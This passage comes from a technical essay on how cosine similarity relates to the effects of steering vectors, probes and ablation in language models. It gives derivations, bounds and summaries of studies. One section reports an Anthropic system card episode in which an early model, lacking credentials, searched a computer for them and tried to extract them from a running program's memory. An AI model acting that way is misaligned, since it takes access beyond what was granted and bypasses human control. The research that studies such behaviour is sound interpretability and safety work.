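which is also the cosine to expect between two independent estimates from samples of the same size. If two true directions have cosine c and their estimates have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the observed cosine is about c√(r₁r₂). Psychologists use the same formula to correct correlations between imperfect tests.

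With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, two estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of √0.56, or about 0.75. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.72 by this ceiling gives an estimate of 0.96 for the true cosine, which is nearly complete agreement. The correction is unstable at low reliabilities, where small errors in r₁ and r₂ change the result a lot and can push it above 1.

To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the examples in half, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine between the two directions. This cosine, r, is the reliability of a half-size sample. Doubling the sample halves the squared length of the noise, so the full sample has reliability 2r/(1 + r). If r is 0.65, for example, the full sample's reliability is about 0.79.

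The ceiling is valid only if the two directions were estimated from independent samples. If the samples share examples, they share noise, and the observed cosine can exceed the ceiling without any real similarity. The split also has to keep related examples in the same half. With many recordings from a few people, a random split puts the same voices in both halves and makes the direction look more reliable than it is. The probe weights with cosines of 0.82 to 0.84 in the previous section came from overlapping training sets, so those cosines also overstate the probes' reliability.

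*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* split its data by speaker, with five people in each half. The angry direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. For happy, the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. If surprise is about as reliable as angry, the corrected cosine between them is 0.60/0.65, or 0.92. These data hardly distinguish the two directions, though 0.60 would look like moderate similarity without the ceiling. Sadness was more distinct, with a cosine between halves 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

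The study also compared these cosines with those from all ten speakers and attributed about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared voices. This is probably an overestimate, because directions from five speakers are noisier than directions from ten. A fall in reliability from 0.79 to 0.65 would lower a cosine by about 18% even if shared voices had no effect.

### Stretching an axis changes the cosine

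In the first section's toy model, rescaling an entry and undoing it later changed the cosine between a probe and a steering vector but left the outputs unchanged. Such a rescaling can also change the cosine between two steering vectors. For example, the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71. Multiplying the second entry by ten turns these vectors into (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls to 0.10.

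Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) give the best-known demonstration of this problem in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study recommender systems that learn a vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. One common training objective depends only on these dot products, so doubling one entry in every user vector and halving the same entry in every item vector leaves the objective unchanged but changes the cosines between items. In one special case, an equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

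A second objective penalises the lengths of the user and item vectors separately, which rules out such rescaling and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the axes can no longer be rescaled freely, because rescaling would change those lengths. The published proof overlooks special arrangements in which the changes in length cancel out, but the conclusion holds for many items in varied positions. Dividing vectors by their lengths after training, as when a finished steering vector is scaled to length 1, does not help, because any stretching has already altered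 their angles. Bouhsine also concedes that the problem is real in deep networks, where several training techniques affect the scale of each layer.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, transformed the last hidden layer of two small trained image classifiers and applied the inverse to the final weights, which left every prediction unchanged. The cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a convolutional network for photographs. In both networks, roughly 8 of an activation's 10 nearest neighbours stayed the same. The sizes of these changes depend on the transformation Cain chose, so they don't show how much the geometry varies between ordinary training runs.

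### What normalisation layers rule out

In Cain's networks, only a linear step followed the transformed activations, so the change was easy to undo. In most current language models, each attention and MLP block first normalises its input activation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain.

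This division prevents later weights from undoing a stretch. RMSNorm without gains turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If the network first stretches the activation to (3, 40), normalises it and then divides the second entry by ten, the result is (0.11, 0.14), about an eighth of what it was without the stretch. For (4, 3), the same steps give about a sixth. The factor differs between inputs, so no fixed set of weights can correct for it.

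With RMSNorm, rotating the whole residual stream or multiplying all of it by one positive number still leaves the network's output unchanged if the later weights are adjusted to compensate. If activations can point in any direction, these are the only linear changes that can be compensated for in this way, and neither changes the cosine similarity between two directions.

An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average entry of each activation. A component along (1, 1, …, 1) therefore has no effect on later layers, but it still counts in the cosine. In models with LayerNorm, it makes sense to subtract each direction's average entry before computing the cosine.

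This protection applies to the residual stream before normalisation. Immediately after normalisation, multiplying a gain by ten and dividing the matching weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, so the stretching problem returns. The problem is worse inside attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention any invertible transformation of the queries can be offset by another of the keys, so the cosine between two keys can change without changing the function the model computes.

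Even in the residual stream, normalisation doesn't show that ordinary cosine is the right measure of similarity. Two training runs could produce models that behave alike but have different angles between the directions for the same concepts. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that a researcher must show that a cosine is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything beyond one trained model. Jiang and colleagues offer some theoretical support for ordinary cosine. They argue that gradient descent tends to place independent concepts nearly at right angles, even though the training objective doesn't require it. However, they show this in a simplified model of next-word prediction.

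### Whitened cosine

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The whitened cosine of two steering vectors u and v is the ordinary cosine after this step:

uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations. Stretching an axis changes both the directions and the covariance, and the two changes cancel in the whitened cosine. If the two axes have variances of 1 and 16, the whitened cosine of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.97. After the tenfold stretch, the variances are 1 and 1,600, and the whitened cosine is still 0.97.

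When u and v are mean differences and Σ is the within-class covariance, Σ⁻¹u is the Fisher discriminant, the best linear detector for u's concept. The numerator of the whitened cosine is then the amount by which adding v raises that detector's score. A high whitened cosine therefore means that steering with v makes the activation score more like one that contains u's concept, though later layers may not respond to that change.

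Probe directions need a different formula because stretching an axis changes them in the opposite way to steering vectors (see the first section). For two probe directions w and x, the adjusted cosine is wᵀΣx divided by √(wᵀΣw × xᵀΣx), which is the correlation between their scores. For a probe w and a steering vector v, it is w·v divided by √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣ⁻¹v). The table uses variances of 1 and 16.

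| Pair | Ordinary cosine | Adjusted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Probe directions (1, 1) and (1, -1) | 0 | -0.88 |
| Probe direction (1, 0.125) and steering vector (1, 2) | 0.55 | 1 |

The two probe directions in the table are orthogonal, but their scores are strongly correlated. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) makes the general point that a classifier can be orthogonal to a concept's vector even when its outputs depend statistically on the concept. The last row compares the discriminant and the mean difference from the previous section. Their adjusted cosine is 1 because they differ only by the covariance correction.

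However, the whitened cosine depends on which texts supply the covariance, and on whether the researcher uses the variation within classes or across all activations. With few examples, the researcher must also add a term like the previous section's λI to Σ, and the cosine will then depend on λ. Whitening also magnifies low-variance axes, where noise can outweigh the signal, so the researcher has to recompute the baselines and the noise ceiling with the same formula. Whitening doesn't always give better forecasts of side effects, either. Ong and colleagues found that it did best on Gemma models, but that ordinary cosine did best on Qwen2.5-7B.

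### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues base the geometry on the meanings of concepts instead of the spread of activations. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word cannot be changed into both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product and makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

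Their method works at the model's output, where each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y). The model scores a word by the dot product of γ(y) with the final context vector λ. The direction for male-to-female is an average of differences such as γ("queen") - γ("king"). For two such directions a and b, Park and colleagues use

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary, with every word counted equally. In practice this is a whitened dot product whose covariance comes from output words.

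The derivation assumes that each concept has two values, that the output word reveals which one applies, and that some causal inner product exists. It also requires as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions. Separable concepts must be uncorrelated across randomly chosen vocabulary words, so that knowing that a word is French gives almost no information about its gender.

These assumptions still don't determine a unique inner product. In d dimensions they leave d positive numbers free, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1 for convenience. Separable concepts are orthogonal for any choice of these numbers, but the cosine between related concepts, such as two language pairs, depends on the choice.

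If the assumptions hold, the inner product converts a direction for reading a concept into one for writing it. The steering vector for a is Cov(γ)⁻¹a, and adding it to λ raises the odds of the target concept without changing those of separable ones. Part of this follows from algebra alone, without the assumptions. The log of the odds of "queen" over "king" is λ·(γ("queen") - γ("king")), so adding any vector to λ changes it by that vector's dot product with this difference. If ⟨a, b⟩ = 0, adding the steering vector for a doesn't change the odds between two words whose difference lies exactly along b, though the differences between real word pairs lie only roughly along b.

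Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and language. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs only, which avoids the shared-example problem described above. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences between words in the held-out pairs aligned with that direction much better than differences between random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, while verb forms and language pairs formed clusters. The steering vectors also worked as predicted in the examples. Adding a large enough multiple of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most probable next word after "Long live the" and pushed "king" out of the top five.

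The near-zero values are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique by Golechha and colleagues, finds the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect it. The random baseline predicts this. Whitening makes the word vectors vary equally in all directions, so unrelated differences have cosines of around 1/√d whether or not the concepts are causally separable. Lee and colleagues also treat the orthogonality of random concepts as weakening the original evidence. The clusters of related concepts are more informative, because whitening alone would not produce them.

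Park et al. later extended the method to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tested more than 900 concepts on Gemma and LLaMA-3 (*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*). Golechha and colleagues' critique also covers that paper. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to compare concepts for different languages.

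For most steering vectors, though, the causal inner product offers no guarantee. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the original method needs pairs of single-token words, which a concept such as truthfulness doesn't have. Refusal has no obvious set of pairs either. Park and colleagues also say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. The covariance of the word vectors contains no information about the nonlinear steps between those layers and the output.

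## What a given cosine implies about the effect

Suppose that steering with a vector u changes a behaviour, and that another vector v has a cosine of 0.9 with u. For small pushes, we can calculate the exact range of effects v could have. v could have several times u's effect, or a large effect in the opposite direction. Its actual effect depends on how the later layers respond to the part of v that differs from u.

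### The effect of a small push

Take a measure of behaviour that varies smoothly with the activation, such as the log-odds that the model starts its reply with a refusal. Its effect gradient g is the direction in activation space along which a small push raises the measure most, for a given input. The length of g is the rise per unit of push. Researchers can compute g by backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training. If v is a unit vector, adding εv to the activation changes the measure by about

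ε(v·g) = ε‖g‖ cos(v, g)

For a given input, ‖g‖ is the same for every steering vector, so the effects of two small pushes of equal length are proportional to their cosines with g. The formula does not include the cosine between the two pushes.

The toy model from the first section has a refusal direction r = (3, 0, 4) and a probe direction w = (1, 2, 2), with a cosine of 0.73 between them. Suppose g = (2, -1, 2) for some request. A push of length 0.1 along r raises the measure by 0.1 × (0.6×2 + 0.8×2) = 0.28, and the same push along w raises it by 0.1 × (2 - 2 + 4)/3 = 0.13, a little under half as much. If g is (2, 1, 2) instead, the cosine between r and w is still 0.73 and the push along r still raises the measure by 0.28, but the push along w now raises it by 0.27.

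### How far apart the effects of similar vectors can be

Let u and v be unit vectors, c the cosine between them, and a the cosine of u with g. We can split v and the unit vector along g into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

v = cu + √(1 - c²) m

g/‖g‖ = au + √(1 - a²) n

Here m and n are unit vectors orthogonal to u. Multiplying the two lines gives

cos(v, g) = ac + √((1 - a²)(1 - c²)) (m·n)

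Since m·n lies between -1 and 1, the cosine of v with g lies within ac ± √((1 - a²)(1 - c²)). Both ends are possible, because m can point along n or directly away from it. The LessWrong essay *when is correlation transitive* gives this proof for correlations, which are cosines between centred lists of data. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) derives the same bound from the fact that the angle between v and g is at most the sum of the angles from v to u and from u to g, and at least the difference between them.

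For a = 0.1 and c = 0.9, ac is 0.09 and the square root is 0.43, so the cosine of v with g lies between -0.34 and 0.52. The angle between u and g is 84 degrees and the angle between u and v is 26 degrees, so v is between 58 and 110 degrees from g. At the same small dose, the effect of v could be anywhere from about five times that of u to more than three times as large in the opposite direction.

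If a and c are both positive, v is certain to push the behaviour the same way as u only when ac is greater than √((1 - a²)(1 - c²)). Squaring both sides gives a²c² > 1 - a² - c² + a²c², which simplifies to

a² + c² > 1

R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the same condition for correlations. With a = 0.1, the cosine between u and v must exceed 0.995. The table shows the range for other combinations, and its last column gives the average and standard deviation for a random mismatch in 4,096 dimensions.

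| Cosine of u with v (c) | Cosine of u with g (a) | Possible cosines of v with g | If the mismatch is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.100 ± 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | -0.04 to 0.24 | 0.099 ± 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | -0.34 to 0.52 | 0.090 ± 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 | 0.450 ± 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | -0.81 to 0.91 | 0.050 ± 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.1 | -0.99 to 0.99 | 0.000 ± 0.016 |

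### Random and structured mismatch

The worst case occurs only when the part of v outside u lines up with the effect gradient or its opposite. If that part points in a random direction, m·n averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√(d - 1), which is 0.0156 for d = 4,096. Multiplying by 0.43 gives 0.007, so the cosine of v with g is 0.090 ± 0.007. This means v has about 90% of u's effect, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the cosine between u and v predicts the effect very well.

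This is the average case, and *When is correlation transitive* proves that the expected value is ac. Sadeghi and Becker's predicted steering curve, in an earlier section, relies on the same assumption, that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes behaviour. Even when the mismatch is random, the prediction is accurate only if a is well above 1/√d. If a is 0.02, the expected cosine of v with g is 0.018 ± 0.007, so v has 90% of u's effect, plus or minus 34 percentage points.

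Two directions u and v with a cosine of 0.9 can differ systematically by more than one might expect. The part of v orthogonal to u has 19% of v's squared length, but 44% of its length. Suppose u comes from harmful and harmless requests in English, and v comes from similar requests but with all the harmful ones in French. The orthogonal part of v would then include a push towards French, which strongly affects the next word that later layers produce. If the behavioural measure counts English refusal phrases, adding v might lower the count even though adding u raises it.

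Optimisation can also produce a structured mismatch, because adjusting u to change the output more adds a component along g. Estimation noise is closer to random, but it is largest along the axes where activations vary most. If the later layers are especially sensitive to those axes, the spread of effects will be wider than the table shows.

### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Two directions with a cosine of 0 can still have the same effect. If g is (1, 1, 1, 1), a unit push along any of the four axes has an effect of 1. The axes are orthogonal to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with g.

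Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove the general result in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the largest number of mutually orthogonal unit vectors that can each have a cosine of at least a with g is 1/a², rounded down, or d if that is smaller. There cannot be more because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines of g with a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so k vectors with cosine a need ka² ≤ 1. To find a set of k, we choose k orthogonal axes along which g has equal components, as in the example with four. For a = 0.1, up to 100 orthogonal vectors can have identical first-order effects, and for a = 0.05, up to 400 can.

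Tramèr and colleagues used this construction to find small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 orthogonal changes per image that did this, 25 of which also worked on a second network. These changes are to the input image, but researchers have since found orthogonal steering vectors with similar effects on language models (covered in a later section).

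### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Where a steering vector falls between the average and the worst case depends on what the later layers respond to. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four language models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They measured behaviour as the total probability of next tokens that express the concept. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't".

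They write the effect of a small push v as a product of three factors:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(k) × corr(k, Jv)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each token's score changes per unit change in each entry of the activation. Jv therefore lists the score change that v causes for each token. The list k has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. σ is the standard deviation and corr is the correlation, both taken over the vocabulary with each token weighted by its current probability.

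The formula has this form because the model's probabilities depend only on differences between scores. To first order, a token's probability changes by its current probability times the amount by which its score change exceeds the average. Summing these changes over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of k and Jv, which is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation.

For example, suppose the only possible next tokens are "cannot", "sure" and "the", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a unit push changes their scores by 2, -1 and 0. The average change, weighted by probability, is 0.2×2 - 0.5×1 = -0.1, so the score of "cannot" rises by 2.1 more than average. Its probability therefore rises at a rate of 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42 per unit of push.

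- σ(Jv) is 1.14. Shafran and Geva call this factor *capacity*. It measures how much the push changes the output in any way at all.
- σ(k) is 0.4. They call it *responsiveness*. It equals √(P(1 - P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is largest at P = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.
- corr(k, Jv) is 0.92. They call it *alignment*. It measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over the others.

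The product is again 0.42 and equals v·g for this measure, so Shafran and Geva's formula is the dot product from the start of this section, factored differently. Alignment is also a cosine, but it compares changes in the output instead of vectors in activation space.

#### The sensitive subspace

Capacity predicts how much a push changes the output overall. For a push of length α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token distributions should be about ½α² times the squared capacity. Shafran and Geva tested this with 64 random directions and 14 push lengths from 0.3 to 128, and the observed divergences closely followed the predictions.

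High capacity is concentrated in few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used a formula that gives n when n orthogonal directions share all the sensitivity equally. The median count was 25 in Gemma, 47 in Llama, 30 in Mistral and 23 in Qwen, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. The sensitive subspace also changes with the input.

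This makes a structured mismatch much easier to produce. Suppose again that a is 0.1 and c is 0.9, but that the part of v orthogonal to u points in a random direction within a 30-dimensional sensitive subspace that contains g. The standard deviation of m·n is then 1/√30, or 0.18, so the cosine of v with g has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.08. v would then push the behaviour in the wrong direction about one time in eight.

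At the same length, mean differences have 90% more capacity than random directions, and logistic-regression probes have 38% more. Shafran and Geva report that mean differences have 26% more capacity than probes. (Dividing 1.90 by 1.38 would give 38%, so they presumably aggregated each comparison separately over models and layers.) Lower capacity helps explain why probe directions often steer less well, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Sadeghi and Becker matched side effects, which roughly equalises capacity. Their best detectors of truthfulness were probably also less aligned with the behaviour.

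Even a mean difference lies mostly outside the sensitive subspace. If 0.7% of the directions shared all the sensitivity equally, a random vector would have 0.7% of its squared length in the subspace they span. A vector with 1.9 times the capacity would have 1.9² times that share, or about 2.5%. The effect gradient lies entirely within this subspace, so its cosine with that vector would be at most √0.025, or about 0.16. This figure is rough because real sensitivities are uneven, but it suggests that a = 0.1 is realistic for a working steering vector.

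#### Which factor limits the effect

Shafran and Geva then applied the mean differences to 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top quarter of each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's probability rose 84% less when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering towards the concept made it less likely. When all three were low, the effect was close to zero.

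Some of this follows from arithmetic, because a product is small when one of its factors is small. The experiment also shows that the formula still works for pushes of a practical size, and that each factor varies a lot in ordinary text. The size of the reductions also depends on comparing the top and bottom quarters.

Responsiveness does not depend on the direction of the steering vector, so no cosine between vectors can account for it. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the 2.5% most likely, even when the direction was random. In a vocabulary of 100,000, that 2.5% is 2,500 tokens, enough to cover most plausible next words. But if a prompt makes a concept's words very unlikely, even a well-aligned vector adds little probability to them.

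The measure of concept expression is crude. A token counts as expressing a concept if it appeared in the generated examples of the concept and never in the neutral examples, so some words probably count by accident. The measure also misses concepts that a model expresses through the structure of an argument or a choice of action.

#### Restricting a probe to the sensitive subspace

If insensitive directions make probes steer badly, removing those directions should help. Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivities over their training texts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained probes restricted to the span of those directions. They call these causal probes.

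An AI judge scored the steered text, combining concept expression and fluency into one number. The median score for causal probes was 118% higher than for ordinary probes in Gemma, 57% higher in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Causal probes often steered about as well as mean differences, the simplest method, so the restriction mostly makes probes that classify well also steer well and does not produce a better steering vector than that method.

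Shafran and Geva chose the best push length separately for each method, so an ordinary probe could have made up for its low capacity with a longer push. It still scored lower, which suggests either that its insensitive part does harm when the push is long, or that the restriction also improved alignment.

### One direction with different effects

When c is 1, u and v are the same unit vector, so the range in the bound shrinks to a single value. But the effect still depends on g, which depends on the input and the weights of the later layers, so two experiments can use the same direction and get different effects.

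Shafran and Geva computed, for each concept and context, the direction that best promotes the concept relative to how much it disturbs the output overall. For the same concept in two contexts, these directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and in most models their cosine stayed below 0.2 even in late layers. The cosines may exaggerate the differences, because the calculation magnifies directions to which the output is barely sensitive. A second test avoids that problem by measuring effects on the output. A direction moved from one context to another had less than 10% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

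The effect can also differ between tokens in the same prompt. In one example, the prompt gives the colours of box A (blue) and box B (green), then asks for the colour of box A. The mean difference for "green" has an alignment of 0.14 at the final token and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". A small push at the earlier word raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as one at the final token, even though the final token has more capacity.

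A single steering vector averages over these differences, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* treats it as a linear approximation. Computing the effect separately for each position improves steering. At each step of generation, Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of positions where the predicted effect was largest. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 model and layer combinations and improved the steering score by 44% on average. Steering the quarter with the lowest predicted effect did 15.5% worse than random. All three conditions used the same steering vector.

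#### Opposite effects in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it, describes a direction whose effect can change sign. The direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of directions called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

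In one episode, an early version of the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. It searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Anthropic replayed this episode while steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Steering against the feature reduced the search for credentials, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Steering towards the feature also reduced the search, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. This happened at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. In some other episodes, steering moderately towards a feature of this kind made the misbehaviour more common, and steering more strongly made it rarer.

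Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both an action and the fact that it is bad. A small push makes the action more salient, so the model is more likely to take it, while a large push triggers a refusal. Anthropic supports this by noting that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, but their cosines with the feature are only 0.13. With 4,096 dimensions, that would be far above the baseline for random directions, but below the 0.15 calculated in the previous section for unrelated vectors in an uneven space. The steering results and the refusals are much better evidence for the explanation than these cosines.

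Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed over post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. This made it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. The system card doesn't give the frequency or size of these changes, and the experiments used earlier versions of the model. But we should expect these changes from the formula, because training the later layers changes g even if the feature's direction stays the same. So even if a steering vector has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart at an earlier checkpoint, its effect may have changed.

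### Where the small-push formula breaks

As a push gets longer, the gradient itself changes along the way. A better approximation for the effect of adding εv is

ε(v·g) + ½ε²(vᵀHv)

H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Replacing v with -v reverses the sign of the gradient term but leaves the Hessian term unchanged. In Anthropic's credentials episode, pushes in both directions reduced the search, which the gradient term alone cannot produce. When v is nearly orthogonal to g, the gradient term is small and the Hessian term exceeds it at a lower dose. Two vectors with the same cosine with g can then have quite different effects.

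The formula is also limited when the effect is measured as a probability. In the three-token example, it predicts that a unit push will raise the probability of "cannot" from 0.2 to 0.62, but the true value is 0.75 if the scores change exactly as assumed. For a push of 2, the formula gives 1.04, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Log-odds have no such limit, so the linear formula often holds for them over a wider range of doses.

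Normalisation adds another limit, because each layer rescales its input. If the steering vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling their sum to the activation's old length shrinks the original activation to 71% of its size, so later layers receive less of everything else it contained. If the steering vector is much longer, the normalised activation points in nearly the same direction as the steering vector, whatever the prompt was.

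Shafran and Geva extend their formula to later tokens by adding up the effects at each position, but that calculation keeps the text fixed. Once steering makes the model generate a different token, all later activations are computed from a different text, and the original gradients no longer apply.

### Why ablation needs its own analysis

Ablating a unit vector v from an activation h means adding -(v·h)v, so the first-order effect is

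-(v·h)(v·g)

This expression contains two dot products. One measures how much of v the activation contains, and the other measures how sensitive the behaviour is to v. If v·h is 0, ablating v does nothing, no matter how strongly adding v would affect the model.

The effect of ablating a direction depends on two dot products, one for how much of the direction the activation contains and one for how the behaviour responds to it. If the mismatch between u and v is random, each dot product shrinks by a factor of about c, the cosine between u and v, so ablating v has roughly c² of the effect of ablating u. With c = 0.9, that is 81%, compared with 90% for addition. In the worst case, the bound on cosines applies to each dot product separately, because v can differ from u in both.

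The first-order formula is also less reliable here, because ablation is often a large intervention. In the toy model, ablating the refusal direction removed almost all of the activation for a declined request. When researchers ablate at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, each ablation also changes the activations that the next one acts on.

Ablating a direction v that is similar to u leaves part of the component along u in place. If an activation's only component is along u, removing v leaves 1 - c² of that component, where c is the cosine between u and v. This is 19% when c is 0.9. Whether the model still refuses depends on how the later layers respond to the weaker signal. If they respond in proportion, most of the refusals will disappear, but if any signal above a low threshold triggers refusal, ablating v may change nothing even though ablating u stops refusals completely.

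## Measuring two interventions and testing whether their effects are equal

Two steering vectors that both make a model decline more requests may still differ in how strongly they act, on which requests, and in what else they change. Before testing whether two effects are equal, a researcher has to decide which kind of equality matters. There are at least five:

1. Same sign. Both interventions raise the behavioural measure, or both lower it.
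2. Same average. The mean change over a set of prompts is equal.
3. Same response prompt by prompt. The changes are equal on each prompt.
4. Same dose curve. The changes are equal at every dose, not just at the one that the researcher happened to test.
5. Same side effects. The interventions also change other behaviours by equal amounts.

Suppose u raises the probability of refusal by 0.10 on each of 100 prompts, while v raises it by 0.20 on the 50 that mention chemistry and has no effect on the rest. The average increase is 0.10 for both, but v doesn't make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request about burglary.

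An average can also hide prompts on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says, and measured the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers. Over 128 prompts, the gap moved by an average of 4.23 in the intended direction, but on at least seven prompts it moved by 1.5 or more in the opposite direction.

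The measured effect of steering also depends on the choice of prompts. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who is wrong about it and one from a user who is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four combinations but lowered it with correct users in three. In those three, the vector may simply have made the model contradict users. Tests on mistaken users alone could not have distinguished it from a vector that makes the model more accurate. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that steering which seemed to repair a model's reasoning often just biased it towards one answer label. Tests on rules that the model could already apply revealed this bias.

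Side effects are even harder to measure, because no one can test everything. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that researchers rarely check whether steering changes only the intended property. They recommend testing separately for effects on fluency and unrelated abilities, on closely related behaviours, and on how the model behaves when the inputs change. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the steering strengths were chosen to keep estimated accuracy losses on three general benchmarks within 3 percentage points. On two tests not used to choose the strengths, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points. The maths figure is imprecise, since each maths test had only 64 questions and 42 of the 56 results were compatible with no change.

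### What each operation can show

Activation addition shows whether pushing activations along a direction can change a behaviour, but it does not show whether the model normally relies on that direction, as the first section explained.

Directional ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on an activation's existing component along a direction. If removing that component changes the behaviour a lot, and removing random components of similar size changes it less, the behaviour probably depends on it. A null result is harder to interpret, because the activation may have had little of that component to begin with, or other parts of the network may carry the same information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also cites evidence that normally inactive parts of a network can take over when a researcher disables another part.

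A third operation swaps a component between two inputs. It replaces the part of activation h along a unit vector v with the corresponding part of another activation, h′:

h + (v·h′ - v·h)v

In the toy model from the first section, the unit refusal direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its dot product with the declined request's activation (4, 1, 5) is 6.4, and with the answered request's activation (1, 1, 1) it is 1.4. Swapping the declined request's component into the answered request adds 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which gives (4, 1, 5). The two inputs determine the dose, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. The swap tests whether the component from one input is enough to produce that input's behaviour on another. But the new component and the rest of the old activation may form a combination that never occurs in normal use.

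Two vectors can have equal effects under one intervention but not under another. For example, adding either one may have the same effect, but if the activation has a component along only one of them, ablating the other does nothing.

### A direction that a probe can detect but ablation barely affects

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked trivia questions, objected to the answers, and recorded a flip whenever the model went from a correct answer to a wrong one. They computed a direction for each model by averaging the difference between its activations just before a flip and just before it kept its correct answer, comparing responses to the same question. They then ablated this direction at every layer and tested the model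 on new questions.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Flip rate without ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 24.0% | -2.1 | -5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 17.8% | -4.8 | -8.3 to -1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 21.2% | +1.4 | -2.0 to +4.8 |

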